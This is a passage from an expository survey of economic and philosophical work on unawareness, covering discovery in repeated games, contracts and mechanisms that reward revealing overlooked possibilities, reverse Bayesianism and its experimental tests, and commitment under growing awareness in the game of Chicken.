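- Nothing that a player observes contradicts its beliefs.

The second half of the proof starts from the final game, where surviving strategies lead to no discoveries. Nash's existence theorem therefore applies if the players may use only those strategies. A best reply to surviving strategies also survives, so no player could do better with a strategy that the procedure has removed.

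The three conditions alone would let a fully aware A stop the down/across game because it wrongly expects B to play "across". The restriction to surviving strategies rules this out, because "across" does not survive for B.

### Players who never find out

Discoveries can stop before everyone sees the whole game. In Schipper's second example, the principal also knows something that the agent does not. If he does a thorough job, she can enter the work for a prize worth 12 to each of them, but he has never thought of the prize. In the first round she delegates, expecting him to work quickly, and he sells the client list. From then on she does the work herself, and they get 5 and 0 in each round, although they could each have had 12. He would have to do a thorough job to learn about the prize, but selling the list seems better to him, and she no longer gives him any work.

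The principal would gain by telling him about the prize, but this game gives her no chance to. In other games, nobody has a reason to mention the overlooked action, for instance because it is a bad one.

What the players overlook can depend on an accident. If the agent had worked thoroughly in the first round by mistake, the principal would have entered the work for the prize. The agent would then have done a thorough job every time, since 12 is more than 10, and the principal would never have learned that he could sell her client list. Both final games are self-confirming, but if players always act rationally, they reach only the worse one.

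Schipper gives another example in which each player permanently overlooks an action that the other is aware of. One of them expects the other's view to change during the game, but it never does.

### Players who think ahead

The model assumes that players care only about the current round, which matters a good deal in the first example. Over ten rounds, the agent gets 10 by selling the list at the first opportunity. If he worked quickly for nine rounds and sold the list in the tenth, he would get 9 × 5 + 10 = 55. An agent who thought ahead would keep his third action secret as long as doing so was worthwhile, and the principal would discover it much later than the model predicts.

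A modeller can allow for some planning by treating a fixed number of rounds as one long game. Schipper does this for two friends who choose between concerts on two evenings. With the payoffs from the earlier example, Clara gets 3 and Dan 1 if they meet at the Bach concert, and the reverse if they meet at Stravinsky. Clara can also stay at home, which gives her 2 and Dan 0, but Dan doesn't know she has this option. She stays at home on the first evening so that he discovers it. On the second evening she goes out, and he infers that she hopes to get more than the 2 she would get at home. He therefore joins her at the Bach concert, and she gets 5 in total over the two evenings.

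Players in the main model do not suspect that they have missed something, so they never experiment. Schipper sketches a way to change this, using a game in which a player can take a certain payoff of 4 or continue along a path that seems to be worth only 3. On that path, the other player has a good move that the first has not thought of. The first player always takes the 4 unless the model gives him placeholders for moves he may be missing. If it does, and he values the unknown moves highly enough, he continues and discovers the move. A full theory of such experiments would need players who plan across rounds, which Schipper leaves to later research.

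### How much novelty does this capture?

The discovery process answers Shackle's complaint about surprise and novelty well as far as the players are concerned, since the principal loses her clients to an action that none of her plans covered. The theory also limits what can happen next, because a modeller who knows what the players have in mind at the start can work out which discoveries rational play will lead to.

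But as in other games with unawareness, the modeller has to list every move beforehand, so the theory does not describe how anyone invents one. The modeller also has to specify what makes a player notice a move. The result that discoveries must stop depends on the list being finite, so it does not imply that surprises will end in an arms race where engineers keep designing new weapons.

The assumption that players learn their own payoffs at the end of each round is also strong. Schipper mentions Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays without realising that the radiation was harmful. In a model where players could remain unsure of their own payoffs, some harmful discoveries could seem good for years.

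### Contracts that mention one action and hide another

A player who knows of more actions than another can choose what to reveal. Chen and Zhao (2013), in *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions*, study an employer who knows every action and a job candidate who does not. The candidate becomes aware of whatever the contract mentions and assumes that everything else will be as usual.

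In one example, a university wants to hire an academic, and its usual contract includes campus housing. The university could also offer her a specially arranged position, which would legally allow it to withdraw the housing. She has not thought of either possibility. Another job would be worth 1 to her.

| What happens | University gets | Academic gets |
|---|---|---|
| Usual contract, with housing | 1 | 1 |
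| Special position, with housing | 0 | 2 |
| Special position, without housing | 2 | 0 |

If the university mentions only the special position, she expects 2 and accepts. The university then withdraws the housing and gets 2, while she gets 0. If the contract also said there would be no housing, she would reject it. The university therefore gains by revealing the special position, but only because it hides that it can withdraw the housing.

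The candidate can protect herself without guessing what the trap is. As far as she can see, the special position gives the university 0, while the usual contract would have given it 1, so the offer looks too good to be true. Chen and Zhao call a contract *justifiable* if, given everything the candidate is aware of after reading it, the employer could not have done better with another contract that she would accept. If she rejects every contract that isn't justifiable, the university's best choice is the usual contract, and both sides get 1.

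A generous offer might also be an honest mistake. Suppose she thinks it is a trap with probability ρ, in which case she would get 0. Her expected payoff from accepting is then 2(1 − ρ), so she accepts if ρ is at most ½, and a trap is more likely to work when people think traps are rare.

Chen and Zhao then let her examine a suspicious offer before signing. If it is a trap, she finds this out with probability c, and the effort lowers her payoff by c²/2. Her best choice is c = ρ, so she looks harder when traps are more common. Because she can check, she is willing to consider offers with ρ up to about 0.59. But checking also makes traps less attractive to set. If ρ is 0.4 and the university gets −1 when she walks away, its expected payoff from the trap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, less than the 1 it can get from the usual contract.

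These results assume that courts enforce only what the contract says. A law that guaranteed housing with every academic post would remove this trap, whatever the candidate knew, but legislators can write such a law only for terms they have thought of. Paying the candidate a share of output, as in Carroll's contracts, would not help her, because her housing is not part of the output.

### Why bidders keep quiet

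Someone designing an auction or a tender may know less than the participants. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules that will lead people to a desirable outcome. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) extends it to designers and participants who have each overlooked different things.

They use the example of a building site near a railway station to distinguish awareness from information. If a contractor tells a buyer that the workers may or may not find an unexploded bomb from the Second World War, the statement carries no information, because it is a tautology and rules nothing out. But if the buyer had never thought of bombs, she can now ask every contractor what finding one would cost. A contractor might therefore prefer not to mention bombs.

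Ordinary auctions can encourage this silence. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidders have no reason to misstate what they think the item is worth. In Pram and Schipper's example, bidder 1 values an item at 2. Bidder 2 values it at 1, but would value it at 3 if she knew of a use for it that only bidder 1 has thought of. If bidder 1 says nothing, he wins, pays 1 and gains 1. If he mentions the use, bidder 2 wins and he gains nothing. So he keeps quiet and gets the item, even though bidder 2 would value it more if she knew of the use.

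### Paying people to mention possibilities

Pram and Schipper's mechanism lets participants revise their reports after hearing what others have thought of:

1. Each participant reports how much each outcome is worth to them, in terms of the considerations they have in mind.
2. A mediator combines everyone's considerations into one list and announces it.
3. Each participant extends their report to cover at least the whole list, without contradicting what they said before.
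4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until nobody changes their report. The mediator then picks the outcome with the highest total reported value.

The designer can't promise particular outcomes for possibilities she has not thought of, but she can promise to choose the most valuable outcome given the final reports, and a court could check afterwards that she did.

Participant i also receives a payment, which may be negative:

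payment to i = Σ vⱼ(x) + yᵢ + aᵢ,

where x is the chosen outcome and the sum adds up the values that all the *other* participants report for it. The term yᵢ depends only on the others' final reports and the final list. Adding i's own value for x to the sum gives the total value of the outcome, so i wants what the mediator wants and has no reason to misstate it. This much comes from an established family of methods called Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms.

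The new term, aᵢ, rewards participants for raising awareness. If i alone was the first to report everything on the final list ℓ, then i receives mᵢ(ℓ) and the others share the cost equally. If nobody reported the whole list first, or several people did so at the same time, there is no reward. The amount is

mᵢ(ℓ) = the maximum of [mᵢ(ℓ′) + i's payoff under ℓ′ − i's payoff under ℓ],

or 0 if this is negative. The maximum is over all less complete lists ℓ′ and all the reports that people could make, and the two payoffs leave out the reward. In other words, i receives at least as much as i could have gained by keeping quiet.

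The main theorem is that complete and honest reporting is *conditionally dominant*, meaning that at every stage, whatever the others do, no strategy the participant can think of is better. This must hold at every stage because participants cannot plan in advance for considerations they have not yet heard of. If they all report in this way, the outcome has the highest total value possible given everything that any of them has thought of. The mechanism then needs at most three rounds of reports, in which participants describe what they know, extend it and confirm that they have finished.

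The proof covers two ways of misleading the mediator. Someone who lists all their considerations but misstates their values can only move the outcome away from the highest total, which they share an interest in reaching. Someone who hides a consideration may gain, but never more than the reward they give up. If another participant has already reported the same consideration, hiding it does not shorten the list. These are the only cases, because nobody can report a consideration they have never thought of. The theorem assumes that people value money the same however much they have, and that each person's values depend on their own circumstances once they know the full list.

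In the auction example, bidder 1's reward is 1, which is what he could have gained by keeping quiet. He mentions the use, and bidder 2 wins the item, which is now worth 3 to her. She pays 2 for the item and pays bidder 1 his reward of 1. He gains 1 and she gains 0, the same as in the ordinary auction, while the auctioneer receives 2 instead of 1.

### Tenders for complex projects

In 2024, several US government agencies proposed a ban on reverse auctions, in which the lowest bid wins, for complex design and construction work. Pram and Schipper argue that an auction can make use of contractors' expertise if the contractors first pool what they know, although negotiation is usually thought to make better use of it. *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025), a shorter account of the work, illustrates the pooling with two firms that have each overlooked one cost.

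| Item | Firm 1, first report | Firm 2, first report | Firm 1, after pooling | Firm 2, after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 23 | (overlooked) | 23 | 19 |
| b | 41 | 38 | 41 | 38 |
| c | (overlooked) | 29 | 16 | 29 |
| Total | 64 | 67 | 80 | 86 |

In an ordinary reverse auction that pays the winner the second-lowest bid, firm 1 would win at a price of 67. It would then discover that the job costs 80, and either lose 13 or try to renegotiate. In the version Pram and Schipper propose for tenders, firm 1 wins after the pooling and receives 86, a profit of 6. Neither firm listed all three items at first, so nobody gets a reward.

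In tenders the buyer pays any reward, and Pram and Schipper prove that no seller can make a loss. They don't prove the same for the buyer, who might owe a large reward to a firm that points out an expensive problem.

In the general mechanism, the participants pay the rewards themselves. With a standard choice of yᵢ, the organiser never pays out more than it takes in, so unforeseen problems do not by themselves justify a deficit. But a participant may regret taking part. Suppose a bidder values an item at 1 and expects to lose to a rival who values it at 3. He then mentions something that raises her value for the item to 2 and lowers his to 1. She wins, pays 1 for the item and 2 for his reward, and ends up 1 worse off than if she had not taken part. Someone who suspects that others have thought of more than she has may therefore refuse to join.

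Rewards may also tempt people to report irrelevant considerations. Pram and Schipper describe a modified version that ignores these when it calculates the payments. This does not resolve the problem of a firm that invents a plausible risk, because people in the model can report only possibilities that exist. The model also assumes that participants know what a new consideration is worth to them as soon as they hear of it. In practice, a contractor who first hears about the bomb from the mediator may need weeks of surveys to price it.

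## How should beliefs and commitments change after a discovery?

A contractor who has just heard there may be a bomb under a building site needs to assign that possibility a probability before she can price the risk. She also has to decide whether to change the probabilities she already had. Bayes' rule, the usual rule for learning, does not settle either question.

Suppose a contractor gives bad weather a probability of 0.6 of causing the main delay on a project and late deliveries 0.4, and then discovers a bomb, a possibility she had never considered. When an agent learns that A is true, Bayes' rule sets the new probability of B at P(A and B) / P(A), which is known as conditioning on A. The contractor can't apply this formula to the bomb because she has no old probability for anything that involves one. She can't reach the new possibility by conditioning on something else either. Her old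 probabilities add up to 1, so she was certain that the cause would be weather or deliveries, and conditioning never lowers a probability of 1.

Philosophers have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities, according to Pettigrew's *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* The best-known proposal comes from *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010).

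### States built from actions and outcomes

Karni and Vierø build the states from the actions and outcomes that the agent has in mind, rather than starting with a fixed list. A state specifies which outcome each action would have, as in their example of the two medicines. If the conservationist can release the moth or uproot the cactus by hand, and the cactus may die out or thrive after either action, there are four states.

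| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | dies out | thrives | dies out | thrives |
| Carry on by hand | dies out | dies out | thrives | thrives |

In general, the number of states is the number of outcomes raised to the power of the number of actions, so new actions and new outcomes change the list of states in different ways.

| What she has in mind | Number of states | What happens to the four old states |
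|---|---|---|
| Two actions and two outcomes | 2² = 4 | |
| A third action, spraying a chemical | 2³ = 8 | Each splits in two, according to whether the chemical would work |
| A third outcome, a plague of moths | 3² = 9 | They stay as they were, and five new states join them |

The agent may regard some of these states as impossible. The conservationist, for example, gives zero probability to the states in which pulling up plants causes a plague of moths. Karni and Vierø also cover the discovery that a known action can lead to a known outcome. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water bred the mosquitoes that spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but did not suspect a connection. In the model, such a discovery gives positive probability to some states that had zero probability, without adding states.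 Conditioning cannot raise a probability from zero.

### Keeping the old ratios

*Reverse Bayesianism* is the rule that a discovery should leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. If π gives the probabilities before the discovery of a new outcome and π′ gives them afterwards, then

π′(s) / π′(t) = π(s) / π(t)

for any two old states s and t that the agent considered possible. If the new possibilities get a total probability of r, each old probability is multiplied by 1 − r. Suppose the contractor decides that there is a 0.2 chance that a bomb will cause the main delay.

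| Main cause of delay | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad weather | 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Late deliveries | 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| A bomb | (not considered) | 0.2 |

Weather is still one and a half times as likely as deliveries. If a survey later rules out a bomb, Bayes' rule returns her probabilities to 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 for weather and 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4 for deliveries. The discovery thus reverses an ordinary update, which explains the name. Discovering a new action splits each old state in two rather than adding states alongside the old ones, and the probabilities of the two parts add up to the probability of the old state.

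Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on choices. Suppose one insurance policy pays the contractor 100 if weather causes the main delay, and another pays 150 if deliveries do. Each is worth 60 to her on average, so she is indifferent between them. Neither pays anything for a bomb. Karni and Vierø's main condition is that a discovery should not change how she ranks two options that give the same result in all the new states. She should therefore still be indifferent, so 100 times the new probability of weather must equal 150 times the new probability of deliveries, which keeps the ratio of the two probabilities at 1.5. They also require that the discovery not change how she ranks lotteries with known odds over the old outcomes. Without this condition, a change in her choices might reflect new values instead of new beliefs.

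The rule does not determine the 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism does not determine an agent's first probabilities either. In Savage's theory, the modeller infers those from the agent's choices, and can infer the 0.2 in the same way from the contractor's choices after she hears about bombs. This is a fair answer for a modeller who wants to describe the contractor, but it does not help her, because she needs the number in order to choose.

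*Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption about actions that restricts the new probabilities further. When discoveries come from repeated draws, the counting rules that Schipper studied give specific probabilities. After ten draws, six of one object and four of another, De Morgan's rule gives these objects probabilities of 6/11 and 4/11 and leaves 1/11 for something new. If the next draw is new, they become 6/12 and 4/12, with 1/12 for the new object and 1/12 for further novelty. The ratio between the first two probabilities is still 1.5. Schipper shows that De Morgan's rule and its generalisation with the parameters α and θ always preserve such ratios, but not every sensible-looking rule for predicting novelty does.

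### Which ratio should stay the same?

Before an agent can apply the rule, it has to decide how the new possibility relates to the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson give an example in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. You know that tonight's film will be in French or German, and that it will be a thriller or a comedy. If you realise that it could also be a drama, you add a possibility to the old ones, which they call *expansion*. If you realise that the language could be easy or difficult, you split the old possibilities into finer ones, which they call *refinement*.

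The difference can determine what an agent should do. The conservationist originally assigned a probability of 0.75 to the moth eating the cactus. Suppose she now assigns a probability of 0.25 to a dead cactus with a plague of moths. As before, a dead cactus is worth 10 to her, a thriving one with wasted resources −2, and a plague −20.

| | Plague as a new outcome beside the others | Plague as one way for the moth to eat the cactus |
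|---|---|---|
| Cactus dead, no plague | 0.5625 | 0.5 |
| Cactus thrives, resources wasted | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Cactus dead, plague | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value of releasing the moth | 0.25 | −0.5 |

Carrying on by hand is worth 0, so she releases the moth if she treats the plague as a separate outcome and carries on by hand if she treats it as a refinement. The separate-outcome column keeps the ratio between the probabilities of "eradicated" and "thrives" fixed, while the refinement column fixes the ratio between the probabilities of "the moth eats the cactus" and "it does not". Refinement makes more sense here because she expects a plague only if the moth takes to the cactus, but reverse Bayesianism does not imply that she should choose it.

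In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) argues that theorists have to deal with two steps separately. An agent should first work out its new set of possibilities and how the old ones fit into it, and only then extend its probabilities. He is responding to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani, which he thinks arise because we lack a theory of the first step.

### When a discovery is itself evidence

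Steele and Stefánsson's more basic objection is that a new possibility can favour one old possibility over another. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. That makes an affair less likely relative to the other old possibility, that they are simply warm friends.

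Suppose, with invented numbers, that you had given an affair a probability of 0.8 and friendship 0.2. People who plan a party together are friends, so the party is a special case of friendship. Under reverse Bayesianism, the probabilities must stay at 0.8 and 0.2, so the party can get at most 0.2, however plausible it sounds. If you now think there is an even chance of a party, you might reasonably lower the affair to 0.4 and raise friendship to 0.6.

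Scientific theories can have the same effect. Nineteenth-century physicists had never thought of special relativity, but they had views on whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed. Becoming aware of the theory and then accepting it changed how likely they thought each answer was.

A defender of the rule can say that "they are friends" used to mean "they are friends and there is no party". If that narrower claim now has a probability of 0.1, the ratio between its probability and that of the affair is still 4 to 1. Steele and Stefánsson find this reply ad hoc. From your point of view, "they are friends" is the same claim as before. A rule about ratios is also much less interesting if its defenders can redescribe the old possibilities whenever the ratios change.

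Another reply is that the agent was reasoning badly before. In Steele and Stefánsson's cinema example, you know that the owner is simple-minded. Once you think about the difficulty of the film's language, you expect it to be easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers. Suppose you give easy language a probability of 0.8, and think that 70 per cent of films in easy language and 30 per cent of those in difficult language are thrillers. The probability of a thriller is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, though you may have started at 0.5. The critic says that you could have reached 0.62 from the start. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you had most of the materials for the inference, but could not make it until you had thought of the link between them.

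The most promising reply divides the change into two steps. The agent first adds the new possibility while keeping the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones, and then learns something that changes those ratios. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step has no obvious cause, since nobody has given you any new evidence about your partner. But you do have old evidence, the visit, which you interpreted without thinking of a party. Suppose that before the visit you gave an affair a probability of 0.02, and that a secret visit had a 0.4 chance of happening if there was an affair and a 0.002 chance if they were only friends. After the visit, Bayes' rule gives an affair a probability of about 0.8. Now suppose you go back and assign 0.05 of the 0.98 you gave to friendship to friends who are planning a party, and that such friends had a 0.2 chance of meeting secretly. The probability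 of an affair after the same visit is then only about 0.4.

In this version, the discovery leaves your original 0.02 and 0.98 unchanged, as reverse Bayesianism requires, but changes the ratio in your present beliefs. The rule is therefore more plausible for the beliefs an agent had before collecting evidence than for its present ones. Applying it only to those earlier beliefs does not fully solve the problem, because Steele and Stefánsson's cinema-goer also relies on background knowledge about the owner, and it may be impossible to say what anyone believed before acquiring all such knowledge. They conclude that no general rule can separate the beliefs that a discovery affects from those it does not.

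### New possibilities and new evidence together

*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) makes the two steps precise for cases where new evidence does arrive. A patient knows that he has one of three diseases, A, B or C. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his test results rule out C2. The patient had no probability for C2, so he can't condition on its absence. He first extends his probabilities to the two variants and then applies Bayes' rule.

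| Disease | At first | With C divided | With C2 ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/7 |
| C1 | (part of C) | 1/8 | 1/7 |
| C2 | (part of C) | 1/8 | 0 |

Disease A is still twice as likely as B, because the doctor's news rules out no part of either. But A was twice as likely as C and is now four times as likely, because the news rules out part of C. Piermont proves that, in general, the ratio between two old possibilities can change only if the evidence rules out part of one of them, and that a possibility with no part ruled out can't become less likely relative to one that is partly ruled out.

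An observer can check this pattern without knowing how the patient divided C, which is useful because the patient may do both steps at once. The rule does not determine the division, so different patients can end up with different probabilities. If the evidence splits every old possibility, the rule allows almost any new probabilities, except that a possibility with zero probability must stay at zero. Piermont accepts this result and compares such evidence to a paradigm shift.

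The rule covers fewer cases than it first seems to. If the cinema-goer learned for certain that tonight's film was in easy language, she would exclude part of "thriller" and part of "comedy", and the ratio of their probabilities could change. But she only comes to think that easy language is likely, which excludes nothing, so Piermont's rule requires her to keep the probability of a thriller at 0.5. Every discovery in the model also divides possibilities that the agent already had, so the model can't represent the discovery of a wholly new outcome. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended reverse Bayesianism to let the discovery of a new outcome rule out some of the old states.

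Agents may also depart from the old ratios because they did not fully trust their old probabilities. In a preliminary note, Schipper (2025) describes an agent that has several candidate sets of probabilities and acts on the one it trusts most. A discovery can lead the agent to switch to another set. The agent would then seem to have violated reverse Bayesianism to an observer who knew only about the earlier set, even if it had updated each set by that rule. Schipper suggests that this model may suit experiences that transform how someone sees the world.

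### Do people keep the ratios?

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020) tested the rule with 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. An urn held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, but participants did not know these numbers. They watched 20 draws, estimated the probability of each prize, and named the lowest price at which they would sell a draw from the urn. The experimenters then revealed a hidden urn of 15 balls, all worth 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others, and emptied it into the first. The participants gave their estimates again. The payment scheme rewarded honest answers.

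The true proportions changed from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.48 and 0.32, with 0.2 for the new prize, as in the contractor's case. Becker and colleagues used two conditions to surprise people without deceiving them. Some participants heard only that the urn contained two prizes, and the first payment they could earn came from the unchanged urn. The others heard in advance that new balls might be added, and those balls could affect their first payment.

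On average, the participants lowered both old estimates by about the right amount and kept the ratio between them nearly constant. The change in the ratio was statistically significant in only one of the four groups, the one that had heard the warning and then saw the high prize, and even there it was tiny on average. A Bayesian analysis favoured an unchanged ratio in all four groups, by factors of 6.6 to 16.4.

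These results are averages. Only 68 of the 343 participants whose ratios could be compared kept them exactly constant. The others' ratios shifted slightly up or down, and in most groups the shifts balanced out.

The experiment also measured whether people expected surprises. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2023), a later presentation of the work, reports that 327 of the 344 participants, including nearly everyone who had heard the warning, gave initial estimates that added up to exactly 100 per cent, and so left nothing for an unseen prize. After the surprise, 284 still left nothing. But the warning affected prices. People who had heard it wanted about 135 to 138 tokens for a draw from the original urn, compared with about 110 for the others. Becker and colleagues read this as hope outweighing fear, though they note that people also tend to ask higher prices for more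 uncertain prospects.

In a second experiment, 174 students in Warwick drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns and gave new estimates after every draw, including one for any colour they had not seen yet. Again the ratios did not change significantly when a new colour appeared. But the students then made the familiar mistake of giving the new colour and any further colours more total probability than they had previously reserved for everything unseen.

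An urn is the easiest test for reverse Bayesianism because adding new balls doesn't change how many of the old ones there are. The discovery is no evidence about the old balls, so Steele and Stefánsson's objection does not arise. But participants may also leave the ratios between their old probabilities unchanged because they haven't thought about them. Becker (2024) acknowledges in the registration of a follow-up experiment, *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, that following the rule looks the same as a null result. The new design therefore allowed the contents of the urns to change.

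The published study, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), includes cases where such a change of regime was possible. In those cases, participants eventually replaced their old view of the urn with a completely different one. People seem to keep the old ratios when the old world is still part of the new one, and to drop them when a surprise suggests that it may not be. This fits the critics' view that the rule is right only when the discovery has no bearing on the old possibilities.

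### A commitment made too early

An agent may also have committed to a plan before the discovery. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict involving advanced AI, examines such commitments using the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Alice's opponent, the predictor, moves first but can foresee perfectly how she will respond.

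| What happens | Alice gets |
|---|---|
| The predictor swerves and Alice dares | 0 |
| The predictor dares and Alice swerves | −1 |
| Both dare and crash | −10 |

If Alice would swerve on seeing the predictor dare, he foresees this and dares, and she gets −1. If she would dare whatever he does, he foresees that too and swerves, and she gets 0. She therefore does best as an *updateless* agent, one that chooses the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it whatever it then observes. An agent that reconsidered after seeing the predictor dare would compare −10 for daring with −1 for swerving and would swerve, so the predictor would dare.

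Now suppose the predictor has probability p of being a "crazy" type who always dares. If Alice plans to dare, she crashes with the crazy type and gets −10, but gets 0 with the normal type, so her expected payoff is −10p. If she plans to swerve whenever he dares, both types will dare and she gets −1. She should plan to swerve if p is above 1/10.

But Alice has never thought of the crazy type. She commits to daring and is sure that the predictor will swerve. When he dares instead, it occurs to her that he may be crazy.

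A *closed-minded* Alice keeps to her plan as though she had discovered nothing. This is sometimes impossible, for instance if she discovers a rule against the action she had planned. An *open-minded* Alice asks what probability she should have assigned to the crazy type at the start, if she had thought of it, and switches to the plan that would have been best given that probability.

She must not raise p in response to seeing the predictor dare, because she would then be back to comparing −10 with −1. If she decides that p should have been 0.05, her original plan was worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she dares and crashes. The normal type would have swerved, having foreseen that she would dare, so she knows that she is facing the crazy type. She still dares, because the plan was good when judged from the start.

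Reverse Bayesianism does not help her choose p because she had only one old possibility, the normal type, so there is no ratio to preserve. She might treat the two types as equally likely and set p at ½, which the Center on Long-Term Risk considers unrealistic. It would be more sensible to consider how such opponents come to exist and how often that process produces one who always dares.

### Should Alice let opponents exploit her?

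Suppose Alice decides that p should have been 0.2. Her plan is then to dare until the crazy type occurs to her, and then to swerve. A normal predictor can foresee this, so he dares, which makes her think of the crazy type, and she swerves. He has exploited her open-mindedness, because he would have had to swerve if she could not change her mind.

| | Against the normal type | Against the crazy type | Average if p = 0.2 |
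|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded Alice | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Closed-minded Alice | 0 | −10 | −2 |

Alice could protect herself by being open-minded except where this would let an opponent exploit her. In this game, she would then always dare and get −2 on average. The Center on Long-Term Risk rejects this version because it gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. Once Alice accepts that p should have been 0.2, she accepts that daring was the worse plan from the start. If she doesn't dare, she loses 1 to each normal predictor but avoids a crash with one predictor in five.

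This is convincing if Alice has a sound way of choosing p. The normal type can exploit her only if she sets p above 1/10, so he gains if she overestimates how common crazy predictors are. If she estimates p at 0.02, she keeps daring and he swerves. If she set p at ½ for every possibility that occurs to her, she would swerve for anyone who could suggest a frightening one.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the question matters for AI because the first driver to commit wins at Chicken. AI systems may therefore rush into commitments before they have thought of everything relevant, such as the other side's unfamiliar idea of fairness. The group sees three reasons why an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded. Staying open-minded may take too much computing power. The agent may expect to acquire beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse. Other agents may also treat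 it differently if it is closed-minded, for example because a fixed plan is easier for them to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment. To weigh these reasons, Alice would need beliefs about what she might think after discoveries she has not yet made, and the model does not include such beliefs.
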